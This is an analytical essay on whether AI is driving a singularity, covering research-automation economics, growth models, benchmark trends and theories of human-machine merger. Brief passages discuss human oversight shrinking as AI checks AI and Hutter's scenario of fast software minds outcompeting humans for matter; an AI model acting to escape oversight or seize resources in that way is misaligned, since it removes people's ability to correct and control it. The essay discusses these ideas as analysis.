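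Even a perfectly accurate index would show only how much work Anthropic delegates, not how much this speeds up development. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But if the delegated tasks weren't holding up development, delegating them would save wages and hardly change when the next model arrives.

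OpenAI is also trying to automate its research, and Ghaffary notes that it published an update on the effort earlier that month. Despite its limits, Anthropic's index is decent evidence that people and machines are improving AI together.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) try to estimate the strength of the feedback. They first note that some writers call a technology self-improving whenever it contributes to its own improvement, a definition that could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. If the third premise means only this, it is true but adds almost nothing to the argument.

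Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary. In a July 2026 research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists wrote that some people apply the term to any feedback at all. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether AI progress has "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on how three effects combine.

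If researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, training a model of a given ability takes about 1% less computing. Further progress then gets harder, because they have used up some of the easier ideas. The economists estimate from past growth rates that research effort must rise by about 1% to keep up the same pace.

The more efficient algorithms also produce a slightly better AI, which in turn helps with research. The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and they estimate that the 1% gain adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points add roughly the 1% of effort that the researchers need. If each point adds more than 15%, progress accelerates. If it adds less, the company has to make up the difference with more staff and chips.

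The estimate for recent years is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate treats this fourfold gain as compounded evenly over the 16 points. At that rate, the 1% improvement supplies only about 0.6% more research effort, and people and hardware must provide the rest.

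Even 9% is probably too high. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and there are other reasons to doubt such surveys. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey the report relied on. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%.

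But an average can hide a rise, and the last few points may have helped researchers far more than the first few. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may become so soon. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says its authors cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

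The speed at which models improve is poor evidence of whether an intelligence explosion has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number for AI research that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 their effects die away. AI research could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an outbreak can grow for weeks while there are still few cases. Progress could also be rapid with the number below 1 if companies spent enough on research.

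So the third premise is half right. A system of people and machines is making AI more capable, but on the best available estimate, it keeps its present pace only because companies keep adding researchers, chips and money.

A defender of entanglement could reasonably object that this calculation defines the system too narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues also describe economic loops, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. Such a loop includes customers, investors and chip makers, so it is much closer than a single laboratory to the society that Evans and colleagues have in mind. The calibration leaves these loops out, partly for simplicity and partly because they are slower. In principle, they could carry the whole system past the threshold even if the research loop alone stayed below it.

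A wider system also gives people more places to obstruct it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why didn't writing cause an explosion?

People have depended on writing for thousands of years and on printing for centuries. Both helped people improve later tools, since engineers who can read about earlier machines build better ones. Yet neither set off anything like Good's explosion, so entanglement may be necessary for a singularity but is not sufficient.

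Computer chips are a more difficult example than books because engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips, so people and machines have been improving the machines together for decades. Yet Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Entangled systems, even self-improving ones, have usually had to grow to keep progressing steadily.

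Evans and colleagues would presumably reply that writing *did* cause an explosion, since it is on their list. But if five thousand years of mostly slow improvement count as an explosion, few people have reason to be alarmed or excited that another is under way.

A better reply is that AI, unlike print, can do some of a scholar's work. Printing gave each scholar more to work with, but only people could have new ideas, and the number of scholars still depended on births, schools and wages. An AI agent can write a program, run an experiment, look at the result and try again. A company that wants another thousand agents can add computing power instead of waiting twenty-five years for people to be raised and educated. Feedback through AI could therefore become much stronger than feedback through print was.

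I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, but it changes the argument. It now distinguishes AI from printing by how much of the thinking the machine does, rather than by how close the relationship is. A medieval monk who spent his life among manuscripts depended on them at least as thoroughly as an engineer depends on Claude, and his dependence produced no runaway. If the argument rests on the machine's share of the thinking, it is close to Good's own, except that it includes people because machines can't yet do all of the work.

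Entanglement may still be necessary in a modest sense, because people have to build the first machine that can design its own successors. It is much less clear whether entanglement is necessary after that.

### What happens as the human share shrinks?

At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If that trend continued, people would contribute less and less to the loop, and the mixed system would become the machine singularity it was supposed to replace.

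The human contribution does seem to be shrinking in some areas where it was strongest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, on a test that supplies the original code and data, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale. Choosing what to do next is harder to hand over, but Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with its researchers on decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans in 50% of cases, and a newer one in April 2026 did better in 64%.

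There is a commercial reason to expect this to continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, a computer engineering rule about how much a whole process can gain from speeding up one part. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%, even instant writing would make the project only five times faster. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the human review.

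Evans and colleagues insist that "humans remain in the loop", with people and AI agents filling different roles in shared institutions. This is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and it is harder to defend at the scale they imagine. They expect eight billion humans to live alongside hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. One hundred billion agents would be about 12 per person, and a trillion would be 125. They accept that most of the minds involved will not be biological.

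They could also point out that language models learn from human writing, so the system would contain human culture however few people took part. That is true of the models' origins, but it doesn't mean the people who wrote the text take part in the system's work, just as teaching a child to speak doesn't make someone part of the company she later runs.

The strongest reply is the economic finding by Cunningham and colleagues that an explosion could begin before AI has replaced every researcher, though many people assume otherwise. Their condition holds the number of researchers fixed and doesn't require it to be zero. If AI multiplied researchers' work by enough, progress could start to accelerate by itself while a person still supervised every project. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's risk report, saying it overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. A singularity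 could therefore begin in a system of humans and machines, and defenders of entanglement would then be right about how it started.

They might not be right for long. The supervisor who approves each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process, and a company in a race has a strong reason to ask her for fewer approvals. She could keep up by having a second AI system check the first, but then machines would do most of the checking too. If the results eventually became too fast and too strange for her to follow, she could still sign them off, but the project would run just as well without her.

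## Is the singularity an event or a process?

A supervisor who signs off on work she can no longer follow might struggle to name the day she lost track. Some AI company leaders are more confident about where we are. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put us in its "foothills". Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers.

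Others think this is plainly wrong. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) sets two conditions for a singularity: a system must repeatedly improve itself, and machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence. It argues that Altman's systems meet neither, because developers fix a language model's internal numbers before anyone uses it, which prevents it from making itself smarter. That is true of a single model, but the loop that Cunningham and colleagues study runs from one model, through a company's research, to the next, so fixing each model's numbers doesn't interrupt it.

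In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that there will ever be "a single magic moment" that our descendants call the singularity. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress on them is uneven.

Altman's claim about the singularity is either right or wrong if the singularity is an event, but if it is a long process, he could have made much the same claim in 1995. The distinction also matters for whether humans and machines will merge *before* the singularity, because that question only makes sense if the singularity has a date.

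### Why an exponential curve has no special point

Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he published on his website, The Technium, about twenty years ago, is the best-known argument against assigning the singularity a date. He has since reposted it because he thinks people still misunderstand the singularity. The essay is about the curve that Kurzweil made famous, which stays almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve", but Kelly argues that it results from where the chart ends.

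Suppose computing power doubles every year, so that x = 2^t and today's level is 1. In ten years, the level will be 1,024. Someone who redraws the chart then will plot 2^(t+10), which equals 1,024 × 2^t, the same curve with every height multiplied by 1,024. Once she relabels the vertical axis, her chart looks exactly like ours, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and the final year accounts for half the height on both. The steep rise on our chart is now part of her flat stretch. Kelly concludes that on an exponential curve, the singularity is always near.

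Kelly also uses a less convincing example, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart of major events in the history of life and technology. The chart plots each event's time before the present against the time to the next event, both on logarithmic scales, and the events fall close to a straight line. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn this chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

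But a straight line on that chart means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining, not that growth is exponential. A series like this, with events 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before some end date, converges on that date regardless of when the observer lives. Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 only if he had picked a different list, with more events from his own century. He probably would have, since people remember recent history in more detail. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about how Kurzweil selects his data. The chart is poor evidence of a coming singularity because of how its events were chosen.

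Smooth exponential growth can still cross an important threshold at a definite time, just as steadily heated water reaches its boiling point. Kurzweil's forecasts use such thresholds. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the transhumanist philosopher Max More, Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. If computing per dollar doubled every year, underestimating the brain by a factor of ten would delay each date by only three or four years. He dated the singularity to 2045 in that exchange and again in 2024, so his date, at least, has not receded, although Kelly's comparison to a mirage implies that it should.

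A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what happens next. Max More expected computers to match the brain's power by about 2030, but he told Kurzweil he remained "to be convinced" that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Kurzweil's steady doubling never becomes infinite, but some faster kinds of growth do so by a definite date. Hutter gives the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of an argument by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

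The general form is an equation for the growth of some quantity x, such as computing speed:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here k sets the starting pace, and e measures how much the growth *rate* rises as x rises. If e is zero, x grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If e is above zero, dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t

where x0 is the starting value. The right-hand side falls steadily, and x becomes infinite when it reaches zero, at t = 1/(e·k·x0^e). With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, that takes 10 years if e = 1 and 20 years if e = 0.5.

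| Years | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 18 | 6.05 | 100 | – |
| 20 | 7.39 | infinite | – |

Growth with e above zero is called hyperbolic. The date of its singularity doesn't depend on the chart's scale, unlike the apparent bend in an exponential curve. But after two years, the three columns are still within 3% of one another, so a short run of data can't distinguish the kinds of growth. The distinguishing sign of hyperbolic growth is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. With e = 1, it takes half as long, as in Solomonoff's argument.

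Kurzweil worked through the same problem with Hans Moravec. Kurzweil had assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, which produces exponential growth. Moravec objected that innovations multiply one another, since a better algorithm and a better circuit each double the benefit of the other. Under his assumption, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. They agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Kurzweil then noticed that if spending on computers also grew in proportion to knowledge, total computing power would grow as the square of knowledge, and growth would again become infinite at a finite date. He concluded that whether growth does this or stays exponential depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

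If e is slightly below zero, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, growth is slower than exponential and there is no finite date at which it becomes infinite. This should concern anyone predicting a date for the singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls the growth assumptions behind a rapid explosion "undersupported".

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, by contrast, fits hyperbolas to several measures of AI progress. Pedersen chooses a hyperbola because it reaches infinity at a finite time, as a singularity requires. But any rising hyperbola does this, whatever the data are, so the fit can't show that a singularity is coming. One of the measures is the share of code that AI writes, which can't exceed 100%.

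Physical limits would stop the growth short of infinity. Computers need energy and matter, which are finite in any region that a signal can cross in a given time, and they have to get rid of heat. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, and cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A kilogram of today's best chips performs something like 10^15, which leaves room for almost 120 doublings. At one a year, those would take more than a century, but on Solomonoff's schedule they would all fit inside the four years. Growth could therefore still become steep before reaching the limit, although engineering problems might well stop it much earlier.

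### Would anyone notice at the time?

Kelly doesn't deny that something large is happening, but he also argues that people inside a major transition can't see it. If a brain formed one neuron at a time, then from any single neuron's position there would appear to be only a slow gathering of neurons, never the arrival of a mind. He also imagines people around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One announces that they are all *talking*, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly therefore expects the next hundred years to feel ordinary while something new takes shape, and expects people to recognise it only after it has existed for a while.

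Kelly's recent statements are hard to reconcile. In 2026, Gardels reported Kelly's claim that we are already in the singularity, but Kelly's note on the reposted essay calls a technological singularity "an ongoing illusion". He can hold both views if the illusion is a sudden jump and we are in a gradual shift. But if nobody inside such a shift can perceive it, it is unclear how Kelly can know we are in one.

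History partly supports him. Presumably no one noticed the beginning of speech. Yet Friedrich Engels wrote about an "industrial revolution" in 1845, while it was under way, and newspaper readers in August 1945 knew at once that the atomic bomb had changed something. People can notice a transition from the inside if it happens within a lifetime and leaves them able to compare life before and after.

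A reader of Kelly's newsletter made the sharper objection that phase transitions are about moments when the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, not about rates. Water that cools at a steady rate still freezes at a particular temperature. In a reply, apparently by Kelly, the writer admitted confusing two ideas and agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now". This is a large concession, because the essay shows only that an exponential curve has no special point, and the world that the curve measures may still have one.

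More has argued since at least 2002 for a singularity that does not happen at a single moment, and he titled an August 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, "The Non-Singular Singularity". In the exchange with Kurzweil, he separated three ideas. The first is a wall like Vinge's, which might have a fixed date or might recede as we advance. The second is a takeover by superintelligent AI that leaves humans behind. The third, which he expects, is a "surge", a historically brief passage from the human condition to a posthuman one. A surge does not require the rate of change to approach infinity. People could be at different stages at the same time, and long life might well arrive before superintelligence.

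More's main reason for expecting a surge was that new technologies take time to come into widespread use. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to have widespread effects. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains appeared in the mid-1990s, once firms had reorganised around them. He thought the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones, perhaps by a couple of years or by twenty. Kurzweil replied that adoption is speeding up too.

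In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) go further and treat the singularity entirely as a process, in which intelligence escapes the limits of biology. They date its start to the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. Better models of the world let people change their surroundings more, and the changed surroundings require better models. Farming fed settlements, for example, and settlements created problems of storage, waste and trade that people had to learn to solve. Veitas and Weinbaum call our situation the "brink of Singularity" and suggest that scholars at the library of Alexandria might have felt they were on a similar brink. They replace Good's "explosion" with "expansion", a term that covers both sudden bursts and slow growth.

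The wider term is less useful for prediction. Because "expansion" includes both explosions and gradual development, it can't be used to say which is coming, and someone deciding whether to prepare for next year learns little from a process that began with stone axes. Veitas and Weinbaum are more specific when they claim that society now changes faster than people can model it, which leads to policies based on unreliable models. They cite financial markets as an example. On this view, Vinge's wall is a matter of degree, and forecasters could test the claim by recording whether their predictions at a fixed range, such as five years, are getting worse.

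### Is the singularity a religious story?

Kelly thinks a singularity with a predicted date closely resembles the Rapture, the moment in some Christian teaching when Jesus returns and believers go straight to heaven without dying. Both promise repaired bodies and endless life, and both are expected to come suddenly and soon, so a person only has to live long enough to be there.

More shares the worry, even though he wants and expects a posthuman future. He objects to Vinge's line about throwing away all the old rules "in the blink of an eye" because it encourages belief in a "Future Rapture". He had met advocates of life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He calls them "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil also dislikes the passivity, but suggested that humans may long for salvation *because* they anticipate the singularity.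 More answered that somebody would have had to give humans the longing for that purpose, and he saw no evidence of a designer.

Academic critics make the comparison more broadly. *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics* (Vaccari, 2020) treats the singularity as a myth in which technology takes over a cosmic role that people once gave to gods or nature. The fearful version also resembles end-time belief. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) introduces a conversation with Kelly by citing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Immanentizing the eschaton" is an old phrase for trying to bring about the end of history on earth.

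The comparison with religion is a good reason to discount enthusiasm as evidence. If people readily believe stories of sudden deliverance or doom, then the number of believers, including those who run AI companies, is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it would otherwise be. But the forecasts could still be true. People imagined fire from the sky destroying cities long before physicists built a bomb that could do it. The comparison also applies much less to More's version, which drops the fixed date and the inevitability. Kelly's own version doesn't escape it entirely, since his essay repeats the technology writer Esther Dyson's description of the singularity as like waking from a dream, a fairly traditional religious image.

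### How an explosion looks from inside and outside

Hutter offers another reason why two honest observers might disagree. He imagines a society of software minds, the insiders, living on computers that keep getting faster, while ordinary biological humans, the outsiders, watch.

At first, the outsiders would see the insiders speed up rapidly. For a time, they could record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, falling further behind each day. Later they could measure only crude physical properties, such as heat. An efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone without the key. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. If the insiders only rebuilt a fixed amount of matter into better computers, the result would resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance. If they kept converting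 more matter, the outsiders would have to compete with them for it and would lose.

The insiders might notice nothing. If their minds and their whole virtual world speed up by the same factor, a day still feels like a day, and they could detect the change only by looking at a clock outside. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

Something has happened in at least one sense, because the outsiders' circumstances have changed whether or not they understand why. But Hutter's thought experiment separates speed from intelligence. A society that runs a million times faster gets through a million years of history in one of our years, even if its members are no cleverer than before.

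Hutter also applies the argument to people who try to keep up by merging with machines. A biological brain can absorb only so much information, even through a direct connection to a computer. An enhanced person's abilities might explode, but all the growth would be in the artificial part, and the brain would eventually become superfluous. He calls this "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world". Such a person could experience a smooth process, while a neighbour who declined the technology saw an abrupt break.

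### An event doesn't need infinity

Those who see the singularity as an event can drop the claim that something becomes infinite without weakening their case much. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he compared the change he expected to the rise of humankind.

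That comparison is better evidence for the size of the change than for its speed. Our species has existed for around 300,000 years, less than 0.01% of the history of life. A geologist would call its arrival an event, though it took some ten thousand generations. In *Peri Singular*, Pesce makes this point against sudden singularities in general, arguing that physical processes take time and that their apparent suddenness is "an artifact of the sampling rate". But the lack of a single date for our arrival made little difference to the animals that humans hunted to extinction.

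The economist Robin Hanson gives a clearer model of a break in the growth trend without infinite growth. Hutter quotes his estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth within each period is exponential and has no special point, but the change from one period to the next is a real event. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's forecast that another such change would make growth 60 to 250 times faster. He says the economy would then double every week to month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling yearly within three years of the first noticeable departure from the trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

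Five years is about one parliamentary term, so most people would call a change that fast an event. But Hanson extrapolates from two earlier steps, and estimates of the Stone Age economy are necessarily rough.

A turning point can also be decisive without being dramatic. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" at which tiny causes have large and unpredictable effects, as when frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside. A singularity in this sense might be one forgettable decision in a company meeting. Hutter similarly suggests that we may already have passed the point of no return, like a spaceship that could in principle still escape a black hole but lacks the engines to do it. If so, the date that matters most for human choices would come well before anything that looks like an explosion.

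### What would a break look like in data?

A step of the kind Hanson describes would appear as a lasting change in slope, and hyperbolic growth as a slope that keeps getting steeper. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the better places to look for either pattern. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has been steady since then. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of roughly 16 points a year.

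The index's pace of growth nearly doubled at one point, and the index has risen in close to a straight line since. The speedup came near the arrival of reasoning models, so a single change in technique may explain it, and it is far smaller than Hanson's factor of 60. Epoch AI found it in data that ran to December 2025, about twenty months after the speedup's estimated date. Kelly is right that people see such breaks in retrospect, but the delay need not be long.

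The steady pace since 2024 doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, because two years of data are too few. Also, an index point has no natural size, unlike a dollar or a calculation per second, so a straight line in points could correspond to exponential growth in something else. The index can show that progress is faster than it used to be, but not, by itself, which equation it follows.

Progress looks much more dramatic on single tests. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score at the time was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup on 3 September.

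Steady improvement can produce jumps like these. If a system's odds of solving a typical puzzle started at 1 to 1,000 and improved tenfold every three months, its score would go from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Anyone looking only at the scores would see little progress for half a year and then a sudden leap, though the odds improved at the same rate throughout. The ARC-AGI-3 results roughly fit this pattern. The best system's odds of success grew about 85-fold in the four months or so to 24 July, and nearly fourfold in the six weeks after that, which is very roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, but steady improvement could explain them.

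For users, however, the leap is real, because a program that was only a curiosity when it failed nine times in ten can do a job once it succeeds nine times in ten. Steady progress in ability can therefore cause sudden changes in what people hand over to machines, and these changes come at different times for different kinds of work.

The wider economy shows no break so far. A reader of More's newsletter pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, when an approaching singularity should have produced the opposite. The respondent, probably More, agreed that recent decades offer little support for a smooth exponential, but noted that many enthusiasts expect a sudden phase change instead. Past data cannot count against that forecast, so it is hard to test until the change comes. More's older point about slow adoption is easier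 to defend. If firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, national productivity is one of the last places where a break would appear.

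## What stages could the joining of humans and machines go through?

If humans and machines are merging gradually, it should be possible to identify the stages and what moves people from one to the next. Philosophers have classified the ways a person can relate to a device, and futurists have drawn up timetables with dates, but few of these lists explain what causes the transitions. Evolutionary biology offers a mechanism, natural selection acting on people and their devices together, and this account is also the easiest to test.

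### From spectacles to implants

In 1990, the American philosopher Don Ihde described four relations between people and technology. In an embodiment relation, people look through a device, such as a pair of spectacles, and soon stop noticing it. In a hermeneutic relation, they read a device, such as a thermometer, which gives them a number but no feeling of warmth. In an alterity relation, they deal with a device, such as a cash machine, almost as they would with a clerk. In a background relation, they mostly ignore a device, such as a humming refrigerator. Nørskov applies the idea of embodiment to hearing aids, quoting Ihde's remark that a device becomes maximally "transparent" once the user has learned it.

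Ihde's order runs from the devices closest to the user to those furthest away. *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a University of Twente course text on FutureLearn, explains that the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that some newer devices lie beyond either end of this order. He put "fusion" beyond embodiment, for devices that merge with the body, such as a pacemaker or a cochlear implant. He put "immersion" beyond the background relation, for surroundings that sense people and respond to them, such as a hospital bed that detects when a patient has fallen out. He also added "augmentation" for devices such as Google Glass, which lay information over the ordinary view and split the wearer's attention.

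Verbeek writes fusion as (I / technology) → world. The slash means that the person and the device are one thing, and that nobody can clearly separate the human elements from the rest. His own example of the cochlear implant fits this badly, because the device and its wearer do separate jobs and an audiologist can adjust the electronics separately. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* raises a related difficulty. In Ihde and Verbeek's general framework, humans and technologies make each other what they are, yet the analysis of cyborgs seems to assume something exclusively human that technology only later affects.

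Neither philosopher offers a timeline. Someone can wear glasses, check a thermometer, use a cash machine and ignore the refrigerator within an hour, and a chatbot can move between several of these relations in one conversation. Their terms are good for describing how close a person is to a device, but they don't explain why anyone would move closer.

*Bodioid* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a historical sequence from tools to machines to cyborgs. A tool, such as a blind person's cane, extends the body and leaves the user in charge. The machine stage begins when natural forces replace muscle and scientific rules replace rules of thumb, and the worker then serves the machine. As machines do more while human bodies and minds keep the same capacities, users end up following instructions to operate machines whose workings they don't understand. Engineers relieve some of this strain by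 building machines that respond to people, and by making them smaller, until some fit inside the body. At that point, according to *Bodioid*, the body can enter "the realm of omnipresence and omnipotence".

Few people with pacemakers would say this description fits them. Surgeons implanted the first pacemaker in 1958, decades before most people had used a computer, so putting devices into bodies did not depend on intelligent machines. The middle stage of the sequence is more useful. In this account, control passed from the user to the factory machine and then partly back, so people did not move steadily closer to their technology, even though the account ends in merger.

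### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry
2. Biology and DNA
3. Brains
4. Technology
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence
6. The universe "wakes up"

Speaking to Big Think, Kurzweil called his epochs "stages in the evolution of information". Information is first in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in the technology people build. Each epoch supplies the means of making the next, since DNA built brains and brains built technology. *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (Blog of the APA, 2024) quotes him crediting the fourth epoch, technology, to humans' higher thought "along with their thumbs".

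In the Big Think talk, Kurzweil placed us late in the fourth epoch and said that to reach the fifth, people must create intelligence equal to their own and have the nanotechnology to put it inside their bodies and brains. According to Smith's review of the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, which marks the start of the fifth epoch, and that people will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cloud during the 2030s. In 2024, Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was keeping the 2029 date, though he thought a machine would probably pass sooner.

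A machine that passes the Turing test meets only the first of Kurzweil's conditions for the fifth epoch. Companies that build language models generally don't build molecular machines for the bloodstream, so progress on one could run decades ahead of progress on the other. Kurzweil partly hides this gap when he says that a device he has with him, presumably his phone, "may as well be" in his body and brain. If a phone is as good as an implant, the fifth epoch doesn't need nanotechnology. Otherwise, a machine passing the Turing test in 2029 would not be enough to start it.

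Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that Kurzweil treats progress as a straight line, although the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. He chose the divisions between epochs in hindsight, as he did with his chart of past events, so the first four epochs give little reason to think a fifth must follow.

### How two cells became one

Evolutionary biologists have studied real mergers, called evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which formerly separate reproducing units become parts of one new unit on which natural selection acts. The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Its ancestors were two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, which lived and reproduced separately before forming an association that was probably loose at first. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply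 the cell with energy but have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone. When the cell divides, its daughter cells get both partners, so a mutation that helps one partner at the other's expense usually ends up harming both.

Many species depend on each other without becoming one individual. Bees and flowers depend on each other, for example, but a bee does not pass on the flowers it visited to its young. The microbes became one individual because they began to reproduce as a single unit.

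Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, asks how such a change starts. Natural selection needs units that vary, reproduce, and resemble their parents in ways that affect how many offspring they leave. A new partnership lacks most of these properties. Two microbes that happen to live together do not yet reproduce as a pair, so selection on pairs cannot explain how they began to do so.

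Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, answers that the surroundings can first provide what the organisms have not yet evolved, which he calls "ecological scaffolding". He imagines bacteria that form mats around reeds in a pond. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, so the mats differ. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another reed drift over and start a new mat, which resembles the one they came from. The mats now compete to leave descendants, although nothing in the bacteria evolved for that purpose.

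Two of his colleagues tested a version of this in the laboratory. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 of these communities, took two samples of about a hundred cells from each, and used them to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixture survived, because selection among whole communities overrode the competition inside them.

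The experimenters were the scaffold here, and the mixture depended on their choices. Rainey expects continued selection to favour bacteria whose interactions keep the colours balanced, until the communities no longer need outside help. For that last step he relies on mathematical models, in which offspring communities still resemble their parents after the outside selection ends.

### From bacteria to phones

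Rainey quickly dismisses the idea that humans will fuse into something like a beehive, with a few breeders and many workers. He thinks this is possible in principle, but that only draconian rules could start the process, and he calls the result "truly horrific". He thinks a union of humans and AI is much more likely.

He begins with the fact that humans already meet all the conditions for natural selection. Their devices meet only one, variation. The algorithms on two people's phones differ because they have adjusted to different users, but phones do not reproduce.

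In the next step, devices affect their users' biological fitness, or success in leaving descendants. A phone influences whom its owner meets, how she looks after her health, where she travels and what she buys. Rainey expects these effects to grow as the software learns more from each user.

Devices can then reproduce, in a sense, when a parent copies the contents of her device, including whatever the algorithms have learned from her, to the device she gives her child. This doesn't require putting AI into sperm or eggs. Rainey notes that some of this already happens when parents hand down a phone with its apps or share their subscriptions.

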